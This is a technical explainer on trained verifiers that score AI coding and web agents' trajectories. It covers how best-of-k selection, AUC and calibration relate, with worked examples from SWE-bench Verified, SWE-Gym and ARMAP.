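# Trained verifiers that score agent trajectories, and their calibration when ranking candidates

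## What a trajectory verifier does and how it is judged

A trajectory verifier is a model that reads the record of an AI agent's attempt at a task and scores how likely the attempt is to have succeeded. Papers also call it a reward model, a critic or an outcome reward model. Its main use is choosing among several attempts at the same task. A language-model agent that fails on the first try may succeed on the third, so a user can run it several times, score every attempt and keep the one with the highest score. Much of the research concerns software repair, because tests can show afterwards which attempts worked.

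People use a verifier's score to rank attempts and to estimate each attempt's probability of success, with 0.7 meaning a 70% chance. A verifier can be good for one use and poor for the other, so the field needs several measures of quality.

### From a bug report to a patch

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once had a bug that allowed usernames to end in a line break. It checked usernames with a text pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The developers replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text. They had to change two patterns, one for ASCII usernames and one for Unicode usernames. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces both the issue and the fix. The agent's steps described below are invented.

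An agent starts with the bug report and a copy of the code. It searches for the name of the validator, gets back a file path, opens the file and finds the two patterns. It writes a short script, which confirms that a name with a trailing line break gets through. It then edits both patterns, reruns the script, runs Django's existing tests for that part of the code, and stops. The patch is the difference between the old files and the new ones. The trajectory consists of the report, the agent's reasoning text, every command, every output and the patch. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, write it as an alternating sequence of observations and actions, $\tau = [o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_n, a_n]$. The successful trajectories they collected for training averaged roughly 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

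Another attempt at the same bug might fix the ASCII pattern but overlook the Unicode one. A third might silently strip the line break and accept the name, although the correct behavior, according to the bug report, is to reject it. Both records can look tidy, with a script that reproduces the bug, an edit, and a rerun that prints the hoped-for result. The verifier has to score both below the good attempt without the tests that determine whether a fix is correct, because outside a benchmark no one has written those tests yet. An execution-based verifier runs newly written tests instead, but the trained verifiers covered here only read the record of the attempt.

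In best-of-k selection, the policy (the agent model) produces k trajectories for a task, the verifier scores each one, and the user keeps the one with the highest score.

### Outcome labels and preference pairs

A verifier learns from trajectories with two kinds of label. An outcome label marks one trajectory as a success or a failure, usually based on whether its patch passes a set of tests. A preference pair is two trajectories for the same task, with the better one marked.

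Developers can make pairs from outcome labels by matching each success on a task with each failure on it. Three successes and one failure give three pairs, but a task on which every attempt failed gives none and drops out of the training data. Developers can also ask people or another language model which of two attempts is better. Unlike test results alone, these judges can rank one success above another, for instance because its patch is cleaner.

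A set of outcome labels includes the base rate, the share of trajectories that succeed, while a pair records only which of two trajectories ranks higher. If a verifier's scores for one task all rise by the same amount, every pair on that task keeps the same order, so training on pairs alone does not determine what a score of 0.7 means.

### Pass@k and Best@k

Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k trajectories succeeds. Best@k, which some papers write RM@k, is the share of tasks on which the trajectory with the highest verifier score succeeds. Best@k cannot exceed Pass@k, because if all k trajectories fail, the selected one fails too. Picking at random gives the base rate on average, so a useful verifier's Best@k falls between the base rate and Pass@k.

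*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) reports all three figures for 16 attempts per task by the open model Qwen3-32B. Random choice solved 22.6% of tasks, the ceiling was 51.4%, and the best scorer reached 40.6%, gaining 18.0 of the 28.8 points between random choice and the ceiling. (That scorer is a checklist that one language model writes and another marks. It is not a trained verifier, but the gain is calculated the same way.) The room for improvement was much smaller in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), where the pool held three attempts per task, one from each of three strong models. The average attempt succeeded 76.1% of the time, the ceiling was 84.4%, and selection reached 78.2%. The two papers used different numbers of attempts, different agent models and different scorers, so their results do not show which scorer is better.

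A fair comparison of verifiers needs a fixed pool of attempts, because otherwise a verifier could score well just by being given a lucky batch. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) generated eight patches per task once, stored them, and had every selection method choose from them. Luck also affects results when k is small, so Pan and colleagues average Best@k over 100 random subsets of their pool.

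### AUC, calibration and expected calibration error

Best@k depends only on the top-scoring trajectory for each task, while AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) uses all the scores. AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn success scores higher than a randomly drawn failure, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means every success outscores every failure, and random scores would give 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it for that reason when comparing scores that are on different scales.

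A verifier is calibrated if 70% of the trajectories it scores at 0.7 succeed, and likewise for every other score. Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which groups trajectories into bins of similar score and plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis against its success rate on the vertical axis. A bin's point lies on the diagonal if the two values are equal, and below it if the trajectories succeed less often than their scores imply.

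Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For $n$ trajectories in bins $B_1, \ldots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the success rate in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ its average score. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, follow common practice and use ten bins. A lower figure is better, and zero is the best possible.

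ECE weights each bin by its share of the trajectories. Shum and colleagues compute it over 16,000 trajectories, 32 for each of 500 tasks, so a bin of 50 can add at most 0.003, even if every trajectory in it scores near 1 and fails. But best-of-32 selection keeps only the top-scoring trajectory for each task, 500 in all. Whether the scores of these selected trajectories match their success rate is therefore a separate property, calibration after selection.

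### Eight trajectories, three verifiers

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Task A is easy and task B is hard, with four attempts at each. Each row can stand for many similar trajectories, so the rates are not due to a small sample.

| Trajectory | Tests | Inflated verifier | Task-only verifier | Reversed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | pass | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
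| A2 | pass | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A3 | pass | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A4 | fail | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| B1 | pass | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| B2 | fail | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| B3 | fail | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| B4 | fail | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Pass@4 is 100%, since each task has a success, and the base rate is 50%. The measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Inflated | Task-only | Reversed |
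|---|---|---|---|
| Best@4 | 100% | 50% (ties, so a random pick) | 0% |
| AUC within each task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| AUC pooled over both tasks | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average score of the chosen | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The inflated verifier ranks perfectly but is badly calibrated. Its failures all score 0.85, so the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, which holds half the trajectories, has a calibration gap of 0.85. This does not harm selection, and it is easy to fix with some labelled data by mapping the high scores to high probabilities and the lower ones to low probabilities, which preserves the order.

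The task-only verifier is exactly calibrated but useless for selecting among trajectories for the same task. Three quarters of the trajectories it scores 0.75 succeed, as do a quarter of those it scores 0.25. But its scores depend only on how easy the task is, so it gives every trajectory for a task the same score. Rescaling the scores can't add the missing information about which trajectories are better.

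Its pooled AUC is still 0.75. There are 16 ways to pair one of the four successes with one of the four failures. Nine pairs match a success from task A with a failure from task B, and the verifier orders all of them correctly. Six pairs are ties within a task, and each counts as half. The verifier misorders the last pair, B1 and A4, so the total is 12 out of 16. But users don't choose between attempts at different tasks, so the nine correctly ordered pairs are irrelevant to selection. Pooling can also understate how well a verifier selects. If the successes on A scored 0.4 and its failure 0.3, while the success on B scored 0.9 and its failures 0.8, selection would be right every time, but the pooled AUC would be 7/16, worse than chance.

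With the reversed verifier, selection picks the failure on both tasks, but ECE remains zero. In the bin from 0.7 to 0.8, the failure scores slightly higher than the successes. Its score is too high and theirs are too low, but the errors cancel, so the average score and the success rate are both 0.75. This verifier is not calibrated in the strict sense, since every trajectory with a score of 0.74 succeeds, but ten bins are too coarse to detect this. The problem is clear from the chosen trajectories, which have an average score of 0.52 and a success rate of zero.

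Real scores show something like the task-only pattern. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, had nine language models rate their own answers to mathematics and reasoning questions, and used the ratings to weight a vote among up to 30 answers to each question. They measured ranking by how often a right answer had a higher rating than a wrong answer to the same question. The rating method with the lowest ECE, 0.005 after a rescaling step, asked the model for a 0 or a 1. It ranked 52.2% of the pairs correctly and was the least helpful in the vote. A method with an ECE of 0.030, which used the probability that the model gave to answering "1", ranked 62.3% correctly and helped most.

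In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used five models to test four measures of certainty, which are computed from the probabilities of the words a model generates. In all 20 combinations of model and measure, the measure separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Neither team studied a verifier trained on agents' trajectories, and training on labels may well produce better ranking within a task. Their results are still a reason to be careful with pooled figures. Shum and colleagues, for example, compute AUC over all 16,000 trajectories together, so their AUC doesn't show how much of the verifier's performance comes from spotting easy tasks. Best@k on the same trajectories can help check this, because it depends on how the verifier ranks candidates within each task.

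### SWE-bench Verified and the faults in its labels

Most of the evidence on these verifiers comes from one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It has 500 tasks, including the Django bug, each from a real issue in an open-source Python project. The agent gets the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix. Its patch must pass two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the fix, and catches patches that break something else. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the older SWE-bench, with three engineers per task, and filtered out those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

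Many faulty tasks passed the filter. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found material faults in at least 59.4% of those 138. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require an implementation detail that the issue does not mention. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working patch that uses a different name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the issue does not specify. The remaining faulty tasks had assorted other problems.

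The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI picked because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. Unfair tests are one reason a model keeps failing, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so about 16% of the benchmark is faulty even if the other 362 tasks are all sound.

Tests can also pass patches that are wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) uses newly generated tests to compare passing patches with the developers' own fixes, and reports that some behave differently. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but scored low on their checklist. They had GPT-5 judge the checklist's complaints on a subset of 100 tasks, and it found 54% of them substantive, most often because the patch missed a root cause or an edge case. Given the judge and the small subset,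 the figure is suggestive at best.

"Success" in every measure above means that the patch passed the tests, so a verifier calibrated against these labels predicts whether a patch will pass, not whether it is correct. Suppose all ten attempts at the Pylint task work, but only the three that use the name `get_annotation` pass. A verifier that scores all ten at 0.3 is perfectly calibrated on that task, while one that correctly scores them all near 1 is highly overconfident by ECE. Best@k is affected less when every attempt fails an unfair test, because every verifier then fails the task. It is distorted when some correct patches pass and others fail, because a verifier can then score better by predicting what the tests will accept.

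The training data has the same weakness because its outcome labels also come from tests, though on tasks that OpenAI's audit did not cover. Shum and colleagues acknowledge this noise and discard any task that no trajectory solved, reasoning that its tests are probably too strict or its description too vague. This filter still leaves tasks like the Pylint example, where a sound patch passes only if the agent guesses a name.

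OpenAI also found that all three frontier models it probed could reproduce the official fix or the wording of the issue for some tasks, and it stopped reporting results on the benchmark. It recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which it has since audited too. Verifier researchers still use the old benchmark. *LatentSift* (2026), published seven months after the audit, sampled 16 trajectories for each of the same 500 tasks.

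## SWE-Gym: a verifier trained on successes and failures

Pan and colleagues trained their verifier on trajectories labeled only by whether they passed their task's tests. The trajectories come from SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 issues from 11 open-source Python projects, each with a working copy of the code and tests to run. None of the 11 projects appears in SWE-bench, so the verifier never trains on code from the benchmark. Getting the old versions of the projects to run took about 200 hours of manual work. After that, labeling takes little work, because any agent can attempt a task and the tests determine whether it succeeded.

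### Origin in school mathematics

The method goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to solve grade-school word problems, sampled 100 solutions for each training problem, and marked a solution as correct if it reached the right final answer. They then trained a second model, for one pass through the data, to output the probability that a solution is correct. For each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score. With this verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Accuracy improved with more candidates up to 400 per problem, then fell.

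The labels were imperfect because some solutions reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a verifier making a single prediction at the end of a solution soon overfitted, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. A verifier that made a prediction after every token overfitted less. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, brought the single-prediction verifier up to a similar level. A small verifier worked well on a large model's solutions, which the team took as a hint that the verifier often relies on coarse heuristics instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

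*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) later turned the same kind of outcome labels into preference pairs. Its verifier selected better candidates than one trained with the 2021 method on the same data. Both verifiers used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original model and trains only small added matrices. The SWE-Gym verifier is trained on plain outcome labels rather than preference pairs.

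### Choosing 2,636 trajectories

The verifier's off-policy training trajectories came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and included 491 successes. Pan and colleagues had already used those successes to fine-tune their own agent, a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder. The verifier later ranks this agent's attempts, so the agent's own trajectories on SWE-Gym, six per task, served as the on-policy data.

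The team kept only trajectories of up to 32,000 tokens, which left 443 off-policy and 875 on-policy successes. SWE-Gym elsewhere gives the on-policy count as 868 and doesn't explain the difference. Failures were far more common. The off-policy runs produced 5,557 failures and succeeded about 8% of the time, while the team's own agent succeeded in roughly 6% of its attempts. The team drew failures at random from each source until there were as many failures as successes.

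| Source | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (off-policy) | 443 | 443 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (on-policy) | 875 | 875 |
| Total | 1,318 | 1,318 |

Matching successes and failures within each source prevents the verifier from lowering its training loss by recognizing an agent's writing style, which it could have done if one agent had contributed most of the successes and another most of the failures.

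The verifier could still learn other shortcuts. The team did not match successes and failures by task, so the task itself can still predict the label. The data-analysis library pandas accounts for nearly a third of SWE-Gym's tasks but only 70 of the 491 off-policy successes. A verifier could therefore do better than chance in training by giving every pandas trajectory a lower score, but this would not help it choose between candidates for the same task.

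Length is another cue. At least a quarter of the off-policy failures ended within nine messages, while the shortest success took 13. A tenth of the failures ran to 100 messages or more, while 95% of the successes ended within 87. These counts were taken before the cut at 32,000 tokens, which removes some of the longest attempts. Unlike the project name, length varies among attempts at the same task, so it can help selection. It separates attempts that collapsed from those that ran a normal course, but it is little help in choosing between two tidy attempts of similar length when one overlooks an edge case.

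### From YES and NO to a score

The verifier is fine-tuned separately from the agent, starting from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Its prompt describes an expert judge who must decide whether an assistant resolved the user's request. The judge must check whether the assistant completed the main task, handled the edge cases, avoided errors, and verified that the solution works. The prompt then gives the record of the attempt and asks for a YES or NO answer. Each training example ends with the correct answer, which the model learns to predict.

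In use, the answer is missing and the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The score keeps only two of these:

$$r = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.60, NO 0.15 and all other tokens together 0.25, the score r is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. Training drives the probability of other tokens towards zero, so r and P(YES) are almost equal in a well-trained verifier.

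The model's probabilities nearly always rank the 16 attempts at a task in a strict order, whereas its written answers would leave many of them tied at YES.

### Why the score can be read as a probability

Every training label is YES or NO. The verifier learns to give intermediate scores because training penalizes its mistakes with the log loss. If $q$ is the probability it gives to YES, the penalty is $-\ln q$ for a successful trajectory and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a failed one.

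Take a group of trajectories that the verifier cannot tell apart, so that they all get the same $q$, and let $s$ be the share of them that succeed. The average penalty for the group and its slope are

$$L(q) = -s\ln q - (1-s)\ln(1-q), \qquad L'(q) = \frac{q-s}{q(1-q)}.$$

The slope is negative when $q$ is below $s$ and positive when it is above, so the penalty is lowest at $q = s$. If 70% of the group succeed, the average penalty is 0.61 at a score of 0.7, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.9. Exaggerating the score raises the average penalty because the increase on the rarer failures outweighs the reduction on successes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) states the general version as a standard result, that the expected log loss is lowest if and only if the model's probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities.

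Squared error, which Cobbe and colleagues used, has its minimum in the same place. This fits their finding that switching to log loss made a negligible difference.

A score of 0.7 from a calibrated verifier means that about 70% of the trajectories it can't distinguish from this one succeed. The score describes that group, since any single patch either passes the hidden tests or fails them. A more discerning verifier could split the group into likelier and less likely successes, and both verifiers could be calibrated. The task-only verifier in the earlier example was calibrated but useless for selection because it put all trajectories for the same task in one group.

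The result concerns averages over the training distribution, so it gives no guarantee for other agents or projects. It also requires enough data for the success rates in the sample to be close to the true ones, and 2,636 labels may well be too few. Finally, the model needs enough capacity to represent those rates. A model with 32 billion parameters certainly has that, but the problem is that it can also memorize the labels.

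### What over-training does to the probabilities

No two training trajectories are identical, so a large model that sees them repeatedly can memorize the label of each one. Every group then shrinks to a single trajectory with a success rate of 0 or 1, and the training loss keeps falling as the scores move towards 0 or 1. The model still gives extreme scores to new trajectories, even though the memorized labels don't help there.

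Guo and colleagues documented this in image classifiers in 2017. In one 110-layer network, the log loss on test images got worse late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The network chose the right class more often, but its confidence scores became less reliable. A developer who watched only the error rate would have kept training. Something similar can happen with a verifier tuned on Best@k alone.

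Language models show a related pattern. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B either on multiple-choice science questions it could already answer or on ones it could not. With the questions it could already answer, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps but confidence kept rising. With the others, accuracy and confidence rose together. A verifier's training data probably includes many examples the model can already judge correctly, since a coding model hardly needs training to see that an attempt that edited nothing has failed.

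Fine-tuning can quickly make a language model's confidence scores less reliable. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured the quality of these scores after each of ten epochs and reports drops of up to 0.290 from one epoch to the next on its main measure, PRR. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian-LoRA* that small datasets make matters worse, since fine-tuning on them often leads to overfitting and poor calibration.

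None of these teams studied a verifier of agent trajectories, and Pan and colleagues report only Pass@k and Best@k, neither of which tests whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. The extent of over-training in the SWE-Gym verifier is therefore unknown. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject matter, and one would expect over-training when a very large model is trained on 2,636 examples.

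### Correcting for the balanced training set

Even a perfectly trained SWE-Gym verifier would overestimate the probability of success, because half of its training trajectories succeed and far fewer of the agent's attempts do. It would give a trajectory with no features that indicate success or failure a score of 0.5, the success rate in training. The agent's first attempt succeeds 20.6% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, so the score there should be about 0.21.

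Bayes' rule gives the correction. It is easiest in odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. For a trajectory $x$,

$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid x)}{P(\text{failure}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{success})}{P(x\mid \text{failure})} \times \frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})}.$$

The first factor on the right measures how much more typical $x$ is of successes than of failures. The second is the odds before anyone looks at the trajectory. In the balanced training set these prior odds are 1, so the verifier's own odds, $r/(1-r)$, equal the first factor. At a test base rate of $p$ the prior odds are $p/(1-p)$, and hence

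$$\text{test odds} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad r' = \frac{rp}{rp + (1-r)(1-p)},$$

where $r'$ is the corrected score. (If the training set were not balanced, one would also divide by its prior odds.) The general formula is old: *Misaligned by Design* (2025) credits it to Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker in 2002 and notes a similar one by Elkan in 2001.

With $p = 0.206$, the prior odds are 0.206/0.794, or about 0.26. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1, which become 0.26 when multiplied by the prior odds, a probability of 0.21. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4, which become 1.04, a probability of about 0.51. The last column of the table uses 76.1%, the average success rate of the strong agents in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*.

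| Verifier's score | Corrected, base rate 20.6% | Corrected, base rate 76.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

So the same balanced verifier is overconfident about a weak agent and underconfident about a strong one. This matters to anyone who acts on the score itself. With the weaker agent, a patch is more likely right than wrong only if it scores above 0.794, so a user who submits every patch that scores above 0.5 may submit some that are probably wrong.

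The correction multiplies the odds of every trajectory by the same positive number, so it keeps their order and leaves selection untouched.

Balancing the data keeps a model from getting a low loss early in training by answering NO to everything, as it can when only 8% of the examples are successes. Discarding failures also saves computation, which matters when each example runs to many thousands of tokens. It is less certain that balancing improves ranking. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* tested balancing with logistic regression, a much simpler method used for medical predictions. Balancing did not improve AUC, and the resulting models strongly overestimated the probability of the rarer outcome, most of all where that outcome was rarest. A large neural network may behave differently, but the overestimate follows from Bayes' rule and would appear in any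 model that fits its balanced data well.

The correction requires an estimate of $p$. If the true base rate is 20.6%, an estimate from a hundred labelled attempts would have a standard error of about four percentage points. An error of that size in either direction would put the corrected value of a 0.8 score between 0.44 and 0.57, which is rough but much closer than 0.8 to the value the true base rate would give.

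The formula also assumes that only the mix of successes and failures has changed, and that successes and failures each look as they did in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) calls this prior shift and gives the example of a diagnostic classifier during an outbreak, whose probabilities should rise because the disease has become more common. SWE-bench Verified also uses different projects from SWE-Gym, and its tasks are easier on average. In addition, a third of the verifier's training data came from agents other than the one it scores. The correction undoes the effect of balancing, but measuring the remaining error requires labelled attempts from the new setting.

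### What the verifier achieved in 2024

Pan and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024, with agents much weaker than today's. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, they got these results:

| Attempts per task (k) | Pass@k | Best@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 29.8% |
| 16 | 42.8% | 32.0% |

With 16 attempts per task, the verifier raised the number of solved tasks from 103 to 160. The agent had produced at least one passing patch on 214 tasks, so on 54 of them the verifier selected a failing patch when a passing one was available. Going from eight attempts to 16 increased the number of tasks with at least one passing patch by 25, but the number solved after selection rose by only 11.

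The k = 1 figure comes from a single run at temperature 0, where the agent always picks its most probable next token. The later attempts used a temperature of 0.5, which adds randomness. So 20.6% only approximates what a random choice from the pool would achieve, and the base rate used above is also approximate.

SWE-Gym's 32.0% was the best result in December 2024 among systems with publicly available weights. A larger system from the company Nebius, with 72 billion parameters and its own verifier, had reached 40.6%, but Nebius had not released the model. Nebius had also collected about 80,000 trajectories, while SWE-Gym used a few thousand.

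The 29.8% at k = 8 comes from a verifier trained with LoRA. Fine-tuning all the parameters gave 27.2%. This surprised the team, who suggested that LoRA's restrictions had limited overfitting. That would fit what Cobbe and colleagues found with verifiers that make one prediction at the end. But the result is weak evidence for LoRA. The LoRA run lasted at most two epochs and the full run up to five, so the shorter training could be the cause. The gap is also only 13 tasks out of 500, and each percentage has a sampling error of about two points.

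It is even weaker evidence about probabilities. *HypeLoRA* (2026) did compare calibration, using RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. LoRA was about as well calibrated as full fine-tuning. Also freezing part of the matrices LoRA adds lowered ECE but somewhat reduced accuracy.

The choice of training data made a larger difference. With full fine-tuning and k = 8, training on the mixture of on-policy and off-policy trajectories reached about 27%. Training on off-policy trajectories alone levelled off near 22%, hardly better than running the agent once, and training on on-policy trajectories alone gave a moderate improvement.

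One explanation is distribution shift. The fine-tuned Qwen agent has its own ways of failing. On SWE-bench Verified, 23.8% of its attempts repeated the same action three times in a row, and 13.8% ended without any change to the code. A verifier trained only on GPT-4o and Claude trajectories may have been trained on too few examples of such failures to penalize them reliably. Pan and colleagues attribute the mixture's advantage to diversity, but the mixture is also the largest training set, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of diversity from the benefit of more data. If each balanced source was used in full, the three verifiers were trained on 2,636, 1,750 and 886 trajectories, and their ranking follows that order.

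The team also trained verifiers for a second agent, Moatless Tools, which follows a fixed workflow and leaves the model fewer choices. These verifiers read the task description, the relevant code and the patch, but not the full trajectory. This time the team allowed at most two successes per task into the training data, to discourage the verifiers from relying on recognizing easy tasks.

On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark, using a 32-billion-parameter verifier to choose among eight attempts per task raised the larger agent's success rate from 19.7% to 26.3%. A 7-billion-parameter agent and verifier went from 10% to 13.3%. With the smaller verifier, results stopped improving after four attempts per task for both agents, while results with the larger verifier were still improving at eight. This suggests that the limit is more likely the smaller verifier's ability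 to tell good patches from bad ones than a shortage of good patches.

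## Verifiers trained on preference pairs and what their scores mean

SWE-Gym's tests supplied an outcome label for every trajectory. Many agent tasks, such as online shopping, have no tests, and people are slow to judge long trajectories. *ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model to produce each training example: a task description, a trajectory that fulfils it and one that doesn't. The verifier is trained only to score the good trajectory higher than the bad one, which is enough for choosing among attempts at one task. But its scores are not probabilities of success, and training on more such pairs would not change that.

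### Making pairs without tests

First, Llama 3 70B, an open language model, observes an environment and proposes a task. An agent attempts the task and often ends up doing something else. Llama then reads the finished trajectory and rewrites the task to match what the agent did. For example, if an agent set out to buy a red shoe but bought a blue one, its actions would give a good trajectory for buying the blue one. Finally, Llama changes some of the actions to produce a trajectory that fails the rewritten task.

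One shopping task asks for two 6-watt speaker units with an impedance of 4 ohms, for under $50. The agent buys a 6-watt unit in the good trajectory and a similar-looking 20-watt unit in the bad one, so a verifier has to compare the product details with the request to reject the wrong speaker. In a bad trajectory from a simulated science laboratory, the agent tries to connect a painting to the kitchen and itself to a bathtub. A verifier could reject this trajectory just for being nonsense. Both labels depend on how the model built the trajectory, so a careless rewrite produces a wrong label.

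Chen and colleagues made 2,436 pairs for Webshop, a simulated online store, 4,064 for ScienceWorld, the simulated laboratory, and 37,885 for the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. They trained a verifier for each environment from VILA, a 3-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. ARMAP adds a layer that outputs a single number with no upper or lower limit, whereas SWE-Gym computes its score from the probabilities of YES and NO.

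### What selection gained

The team tested best-of-k selection with up to ten trajectories per task in Webshop and ScienceWorld, and up to 100 in the Game of 24. Each cell below lists the results of sampling at temperature 1 without selection, one greedy attempt at temperature 0, and selection by the verifier, in that order. The Webshop figure measures how well the purchase matches the request, and the Game of 24 figure is the share of 100 hard puzzles solved.

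| Policy | Webshop | ScienceWorld, unseen tasks | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 52.0 / 50.4 / 62.0 | 50.6 / 55.1 / 57.0 | 9.6 / 6.0 / 19.0 |
| Llama 8B | 56.4 / 57.7 / 59.3 | 20.6 / 23.8 / 28.1 | 2.0 / 2.0 / 11.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.7 / 37.2 / 54.4 | 17.1 / 19.6 / 21.2 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 2.0 |
| Phi 3.8B | 34.7 / 42.4 / 52.1 | 7.6 / 6.5 / 17.0 | 2.0 / 2.1 / 9.0 |

Selection beat both baselines in every comparison. The sampling baseline approximates a random choice from the pool, so the gain over it measures what the verifier contributes. The greedy baseline shows what a user would get from a single attempt, and some gains over it are very small. On the ScienceWorld tasks that the benchmark classes as seen, Llama 70B scored 57.2 with one greedy attempt and 57.3 with selection. Chen and colleagues don't report Pass@k, so the results don't show how many good attempts the verifier passed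 over.

Training helped. With Phi as the policy, the trained 3-billion-parameter verifier reached 20.0 on the seen ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 16.0 for Llama 70B, which was prompted with a few examples to score the same kind of trajectory.

On-policy data did not help in ARMAP, although it had in SWE-Gym. Among four verifiers, each trained on a different model's data, the one trained on Llama 8B's data did worst when Llama 8B was the policy. The differences are small, but a plausible reason for the contrast with SWE-Gym is that ARMAP's bad trajectories are deliberate edits, so even its on-policy data contains few of the policy's natural failures.

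The verifier's most common error was to overlook one of several conditions. In one case it checked a product's price and size but missed a requirement about fluoride, which appeared only in the product description. Accepting a Django patch that fixes only one of two username patterns would be a similar error.

### The Bradley-Terry model

ARMAP's training loss comes from a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the equivalent form that verifiers use, in which the score $s$ is the logarithm of the strength:

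$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\bigl(s(A) - s(B)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. For each training pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed preference:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\bigl(s(\text{good}) - s(\text{bad})\bigr).$$

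Sports statisticians use the model to estimate each team's strength from many matches. Verifiers are trained on much sparser data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this data with a public ranking of 130 chatbots, which is based on more than 1.7 million comparisons. When developers train a reward model, each response typically appears in only one comparison, and the reward model must later score responses that have never been compared. Developers therefore train a network to predict the score from the text instead of estimating a separate strength for each item.

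### A different zero for every task

Suppose the verifier scores two trajectories for one task at 3 and 1. The loss is 0.127. If it had scored them at 103 and 101, or at −7 and −9, the loss would be the same, because only the gap of 2 enters the formula. In general, for any constant $c(x)$ that depends only on the task $x$,

$$\bigl[s(A) + c(x)\bigr] - \bigl[s(B) + c(x)\bigr] = s(A) - s(B).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition about score shifts that depend on the prompt. Training on pairs from the same task therefore can't determine the zero point of the score scale, which can differ between tasks.

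The constant doesn't affect which candidate is selected, since all the candidates for a task share it. But a score of 3 can't be read as a probability. A trajectory that scores 3 on one task may be less likely to have succeeded than one that scores 1 on another. A rule such as "submit any patch that scores above 2" could accept every attempt at one task and reject every attempt at another, only because the zero points differ.

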